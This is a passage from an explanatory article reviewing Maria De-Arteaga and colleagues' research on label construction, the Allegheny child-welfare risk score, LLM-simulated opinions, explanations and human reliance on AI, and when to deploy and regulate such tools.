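They then create new labels, using the workers' decision for calls in the agreed set and the recorded outcome for the rest, and train the final model on this mixture. For example, almost every worker might investigate calls about parents with a certain history of drug abuse, although their children usually stay at home. The new labels would change most of these calls from negative to positive.

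Nobody can observe a child's true risk directly, so the researchers first tested the method on a task where they set the correct answers themselves. They took the vital signs of real emergency patients and gave priority to anyone who would be admitted to hospital, was over 65 or was in severe pain. They then simulated 20 experts who judged some of these groups well and others badly. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random one who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

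A model trained only on hospital admissions scored 0.796. Models trained only on the experts' decisions scored between 0.425 and 0.547, depending on how the experts erred. Models trained on a mixture of the two scored about 0.86 in every version. Even experts who did badly overall had useful knowledge about the cases they judged consistently.

The researchers used 46,544 hotline calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its risk score. They checked each model against two outcomes not used in its training: whether the investigator found the allegations substantiated, and whether the family was offered services. The model trained on removals often failed to prioritise cases with these outcomes. The model trained on workers' decisions was much better at finding them but much worse at predicting removal. The mixed model did considerably better than the removal model on both outcomes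 and predicted removal about as well.

This is the best evidence for the method, since the extra outcomes reflect other parts of a worker's concern and were not used in training. But they exist only for investigated calls, so the test cannot show whether the model judges uninvestigated calls correctly.

The main objection is that experts may agree because they share a bias, which the model would then learn. The researchers simulated this too. When every expert turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, the mixed model scored 0.807, still slightly above the 0.795 of the model trained on admissions. The experts' decisions about women varied enough to keep most of the bias out of the cases on which they agreed. When every expert turned away every woman, the score fell to 0.602.

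As a safeguard, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a diagnostic that needs no true labels. It compares how often a model selects members of each group before and after the expert labels are added. In the simulation where the method failed, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points where it worked. In the hotline data, the share of the top-scoring quarter of calls that involved a Black child barely changed, from 48.8% to 50.0%.

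The researchers say the diagnostic is not conclusive. A large shift may correct an earlier bias, as it would if the health-care algorithm began to identify sick Black patients. A small shift is only partly reassuring, because the comparison cannot detect a bias that both models share. Someone who knows the field still has to judge whether to trust the experts' agreement.

### Patients whose outcome nobody can know

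That judgement looks harder in De-Arteaga's medical research. When doctors see no chance that a patient will wake after a cardiac arrest, most families choose to end life support, so nobody can find out whether the doctors were right.

In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer studied 2,676 patients at one American medical centre. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of them, or 61.7%. The researchers also had a panel of 38 leading specialists, a resource few developers can obtain. The specialists reviewed such cases and estimated each patient's chance of recovery with continued care. For 1,428 patients, three specialists gave independent estimates.

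They trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the patients with unknowable outcomes. The table shows five of them. The last column uses a 1% predicted chance of recovery, a common threshold for doctors deciding whether to continue treatment.

| Treatment of the unknowable outcomes | AUC where outcomes are known | Unknowable cases at or below the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Leave these patients out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
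| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use the most hopeful of three experts | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Use the experts only where all three put the chance at 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |

The usual accuracy test cannot distinguish between these models, but the choice of model could affect whether a patient lives. For 323 patients (19.6% of those with unknowable outcomes), at least one of the ten models put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%.

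Adjusting all of a model's scores would not correct the differences between the models, because which model gives the higher score varies from patient to patient. The model trained on the most optimistic expert gave one patient an over 70% chance of a good outcome, while the model based on similar patients gave under 5%. For another patient, the estimates were reversed.

Schoeffer and colleagues call this problem label indeterminacy. Some of the true labels are unknowable, and developers have no principled way to choose among the substitutes. Using the experts' judgments only where they agree does not solve the problem, because nobody can check whether they are right. The hotline study was more hopeful and used the same kind of agreement as a partial remedy. Its researchers had extra outcomes to test against, whereas nobody can learn from later records what would have happened to a patient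 who died after withdrawal.

The paper recommends that developers report how they constructed their labels and compare the resulting models on cases whose outcomes cannot be known. It also suggests designing systems to answer a different question. For example, a system could tell a doctor how specialists assessed similar patients, which is recorded, and leave the prognosis to the doctor.

### Answers from people nobody asked

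An organisation that lacks data on public opinion can now generate some by asking a language model to answer as a woman or a man. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) offers three inexpensive checks to run before investing in this method. The researchers tried the checks on 160 claims, asking models how harmful each claim would be to particular groups. Fact-checkers make similar judgements when they decide which claims to examine first.

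One check is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model rates a claim's harm at 3 when it answers as men and 4 when it answers as women. Its rating for an average person should then lie between the two. The researchers express its position as:

q = (average − women) ÷ (men − women)

A value of q between 0 and 1 is possible, but if the model gave the average person a rating of 5, q would be −1, which no mixture of these men and women could produce. On divisive topics, only 20% of the 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic passed.

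Another check repeated the same prompts after a minor model update. Between June 2023 and January 2024, GPT-3.5's ratings of claims about Black Americans rose by about two points when it answered as men.

The researchers also tested whether the models produced disagreement between women and men where people would expect it. GPT-3.5 produced differences on a set of harmless statements such as "A circle is round". GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral showed no significant difference on abortion, although women in a small human survey were more concerned than men. No model passed all the checks.

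These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results do not describe current models. The checks work on any model, but Neumann and colleagues treat a pass only as grounds for further testing. An organisation still has to ask real people to know whether the simulated answers match theirs.

### Exaggerated claims

In the 2022 interview with AIhub, De-Arteaga said the biggest challenge in AI was a "lack of sobriety and specificity" about what the technology does. She thought much of her own profession's exaggeration came from confusing hopes with achievements.

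Her own cases mostly involve claims that are true but not specific enough. A company can truthfully say that its policing software uses no arrest data, and a city may wrongly conclude that the forecasts are unbiased. A hospital could advertise an AUC of 0.92 without mentioning that the test covered only the 38% of patients whose outcomes the hospital knew. Either claim would lead a buyer to expect more than the system can do. These studies do not examine her broader claim about where misleading press coverage begins.

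In the hotline study, De-Arteaga and colleagues' model found more of the children who needed help, but they wrote that their evaluation was not a recommendation to use it in child welfare.

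## Human judgement, explanations and regulation

Institutions worried about a flawed model often leave the final decision to a person. This works only if people reject the model's bad advice more often than its good advice, and they can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias is following an algorithm's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. A pilot may miss a problem because no alarm sounded (an error of omission), or a doctor may order a needless invasive test because the software suggested it (an error of commission). Algorithm aversion is disregarding an algorithm's advice even when it is useful, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

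Earlier research had found automation bias mainly in tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing a cockpit fault, and algorithm aversion mainly in forecasts of human behaviour, where even a good model is often wrong. The Allegheny County child welfare hotline relies on such forecasts, and a software fault there showed how its workers responded to incorrect ones.

### Wrong scores at the hotline

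Allegheny County introduced the AFST, the hotline's risk score, in August 2016. It estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home and the chance that someone will call about the child again. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest of these scores among all the children on the call.

When any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also displays a "mandatory screen-in" flag. The worker can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

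For more than a year, the software sometimes failed to retrieve parts of a family's history and entered zeros instead, so some workers saw the wrong score or flag. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. They analysed 11,802 calls, excluding those the county had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation.

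The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among calls that merited the flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers were also less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all the calls it flagged, but 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The difference was larger when the tool understated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the families they investigated in that range, more than half of those whose risk was understated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest.

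The study is retrospective, and the fault did not affect cases at random. In an expanded analysis with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that the details of a case partly predicted the error in its score. Families whose scores were too low may have been at greater risk than other families whose correct scores were the same. Workers could therefore have used good judgement in responding to signs of danger without suspecting that the tool was faulty.

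There is much less evidence on mistaken flags. The expanded analysis contained only 41 such calls, so a figure of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. There was also a hint of automation bias, as workers tended to investigate wrongly flagged calls more often than similar unflagged calls, and fewer of those investigations led to services or reopened a case.

Missing flags were far more common, affecting 1,958 calls. Workers investigated these calls about as often as those the tool flagged correctly, which is the best evidence that they avoided errors of omission. But most calls with missing flags still had fairly high displayed scores, which weakens this evidence.

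The conditions at the hotline also favoured good judgement. Workers heard the call themselves and could look up the family's correct history in the county's records. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people trained with the tool would do as well. A county that introduced a similar tool but gave workers less time to read files could not count on the same result.

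### Racial disparities

In 2022 De-Arteaga told AIhub that she was finishing a follow-up on fairness. She and her colleagues found that hotline workers and the algorithm together were not less fair than either alone, even though the workers had investigated calls about Black children at a higher rate and the algorithm would have done the same.

Fogliato and colleagues expanded the analysis in a follow-up. The table shows the share of calls that workers investigated before and after the tool was introduced, and the share that the tool alone would have selected if the county had investigated the highest-scoring calls. Poorer neighbourhoods are those where at least 20% of households are below the poverty line.

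| Calls about | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Other children | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Children in poorer neighbourhoods | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Children in other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was nine percentage points with or without the tool, but would have been 15 if the tool alone had made the decisions. Workers narrowed the gap by also using other information, which produced a smaller gap than the score did, not by reading the scores differently for Black children.

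The "tool alone" column uses the scores that workers saw, including the faulty ones, so a repaired tool might have produced a different gap. The rates also don't show how many families in each group needed an investigation. A smaller gap is better only if the extra investigations under the tool alone would have been unwarranted.

Another team, led by Hao-Fei Cheng, reported a similar result in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, also published in 2022. But Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges widened the racial gap by overruling low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

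Critics of the AFST see the workers' success as a sign of problems with the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that a tool meant to improve decisions made them more complex and left the call screeners to correct its bias. It also objects to relying on risk prediction. Child welfare agencies have traditionally considered what protects a family as well as what endangers it, and a focus on risk scores can draw attention away from the poverty that brings many families to their notice. A 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey found that 26 US states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare.

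*Better Together* (2025), a later field experiment, was more favorable to the tools. It found that giving child protection workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low risk scores. This may be because a low score gave workers a benchmark to use instead of a stereotype. In Allegheny County, the score did not change the racial gap, so the effect probably depends on the workers and on what they would have done without the score.

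### Do explanations help?

The AFST showed workers a score without giving reasons for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that listing the facts behind each score might have exposed the zeros, but might also have led workers to trust the list and stop checking the original records.

Many companies and researchers expect explanations to help people catch a model's unfair mistakes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), using the online biographies from De-Arteaga's earlier research. They recruited 600 people online, showed each person 14 biographies and asked whether the subject of each was a professor or a teacher. Participants saw an AI recommendation each time and earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

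The recommendations were wrong for six of the 14 people. The errors all followed the stereotype, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors. Everyone saw the same recommendations, but the researchers divided the participants into three groups:

- One group saw no explanation.
- For another, the screen highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "students".
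- For the third, it highlighted words associated with gender, such as pronouns and "husband".

The highlights were genuine. The researchers had trained two models on separate vocabularies and picked biographies on which the models agreed.

Explanations did not improve participants' accuracy. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without them, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. Accepting every recommendation would have given 57% accuracy, so human review barely improved it.

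The highlights did change which recommendations people rejected. Participants who saw gendered words rated the AI as less fair than those who saw job-related words. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that they were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it. Among participants who saw explanations, those who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overrode 31%. But the additional overrides included correct recommendations as well as wrong ones.

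This still affected common measures of fairness. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the male ones, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Gendered highlights cut the gap to 9.7 points because participants labelled more women as professors and more men as teachers, regardless of their real jobs. Job-related highlights made the AI look fair but widened the gap.

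De-Arteaga told Gallaga that the explanations don't "lead humans to make better quality decisions or fairer decisions". The data support her claim about quality. Her claim about fairness is too strong for the gendered highlights, which narrowed the gap between women's and men's error rates. Schoeffer and colleagues object to how the gap narrowed, because participants were reacting to seeing gendered words and had not become better at recognising mistakes. A developer could exploit this reaction by building a biased model that displays only innocuous words.

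*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews experiments in which explanations improved decisions and many others in which they made people rely on AI less appropriately. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people notice when a model used a protected trait directly, but not when it used a proxy for one. That limit matters because, in the occupation classifiers, most of the bias remained after names and pronouns were removed.

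### A different kind of explanation

Schoeffer and colleagues suggested that telling people directly how fair a system is might help more. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation of this kind in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles came from real criminal records. The researchers altered the profiles so that race and sex had no connection with criminal history or reoffending.

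Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which group it disadvantaged and which facts about the candidates contributed most.

Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, as it had in the experiment with biographies, and the chart did not significantly reduce how often people agreed with the AI. But the difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates averaged 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that fairness explanations make decisions fairer. Participants also found the version with the chart harder to use.

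The unequal number of decisions in each condition weakens that conclusion. Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and smaller samples tend to produce larger gaps by chance. A participant with no racial bias and a 60% chance of being right about any candidate would still show an average gap of about 27 points after judging four Black and four white candidates. The average would fall to 19 points with eight of each and 14 with 16 of each. The measured gaps shrank in almost the same way. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter, but by this calculation chance could account for the whole improvement.

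The two experiments also differed in whether participants had real bias to correct. In the biography experiment, the AI made stereotyped errors. In the parole experiment, its recommendations were balanced across race and sex, and the charts came from a random number generator, so participants could not have used them to identify a bad recommendation. The parole result therefore gives little reason to doubt Schoeffer and colleagues' finding. Their suggestion still needs a test in which the AI is biased, the chart is accurate and everyone makes the same number of decisions under each condition.

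### Dividing the cases

Another approach is to divide cases between people and the model according to which handles them best, instead of asking people to check the model. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky et al., 2023), which De-Arteaga co-wrote, presents a method for this. One part learns what action to take in each case, and another, the router, assigns each case to the model or a person.

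Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from new and established businesses. Its loan officers earn an average of $40 per new business and $60 per established one, while a model earns $30 and $70. Either alone would average $50. If the officers handled the new businesses and the model handled the established ones, the average would rise to $55.

The lender's records show only what happened at the interest rate it offered, not what a different rate would have earned. The method learns from these incomplete records and trains both parts together, so that the model focuses on cases that people find hard. It can also send cases to different people according to their strengths, treat consistent past decisions as a sign of expertise, and pass unfamiliar cases to a human. In tests with real human responses and partly simulated data, people and the model together outperformed either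 alone.

Automation bias cannot arise here, because nobody sees the model's advice before deciding. But the router also removes the protection that workers provided at the hotline. If a fault fed zeros into a case the model was handling, no worker would be listening to the caller. The method also needs a single measure of success, such as profit for a lender, and a child welfare agency has none.

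### When to deploy

In the 2023 interview with UT Austin, De-Arteaga said that organisations had already started using AI tools in high-stakes settings without adequate oversight, causing great harm to people. She accepted that good rules require understanding the risks and what a given intervention would do, and that this is hard to learn. Those who say it is "too early" to regulate make the same point, and she agreed with them that there is "a big risk of bad regulation".

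She drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if people do not understand a technology well enough to regulate it, "we should not be deploying it in high-stakes settings". Her argument assumes that people who know too little to regulate a technology safely also know too little to use it safely. It is strong against a company that claims its product is ready for hospitals while insisting that nobody knows enough to write rules for it. It is weaker where regulating a technology and using it require different knowledge, since a legislature has to anticipate many tools in many settings, while a county needs to understand one tool in one office.

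Another objection is that withholding a tool can do harm, since people still have to make the decisions without it. Hotline workers were already investigating Black children at a higher rate before the AFST. Afterward, the share of investigations that led to services rose from 18% to 21%. The tool may not have caused that rise, but if it did, delaying it would have meant more fruitless investigations and more families without help.

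Some of the necessary understanding also comes only from using a tool. De-Arteaga and her colleagues learned how workers respond to wrong scores because a county had deployed a faulty tool, and they point out that no one could ethically run that experiment on purpose. A limited trial can answer other questions before a tool spreads, as the field experiment in child protection did. But a trial still exposes real families to a system nobody fully understands, and in her brief answer De-Arteaga does not say how much an agency would need to know before starting one.
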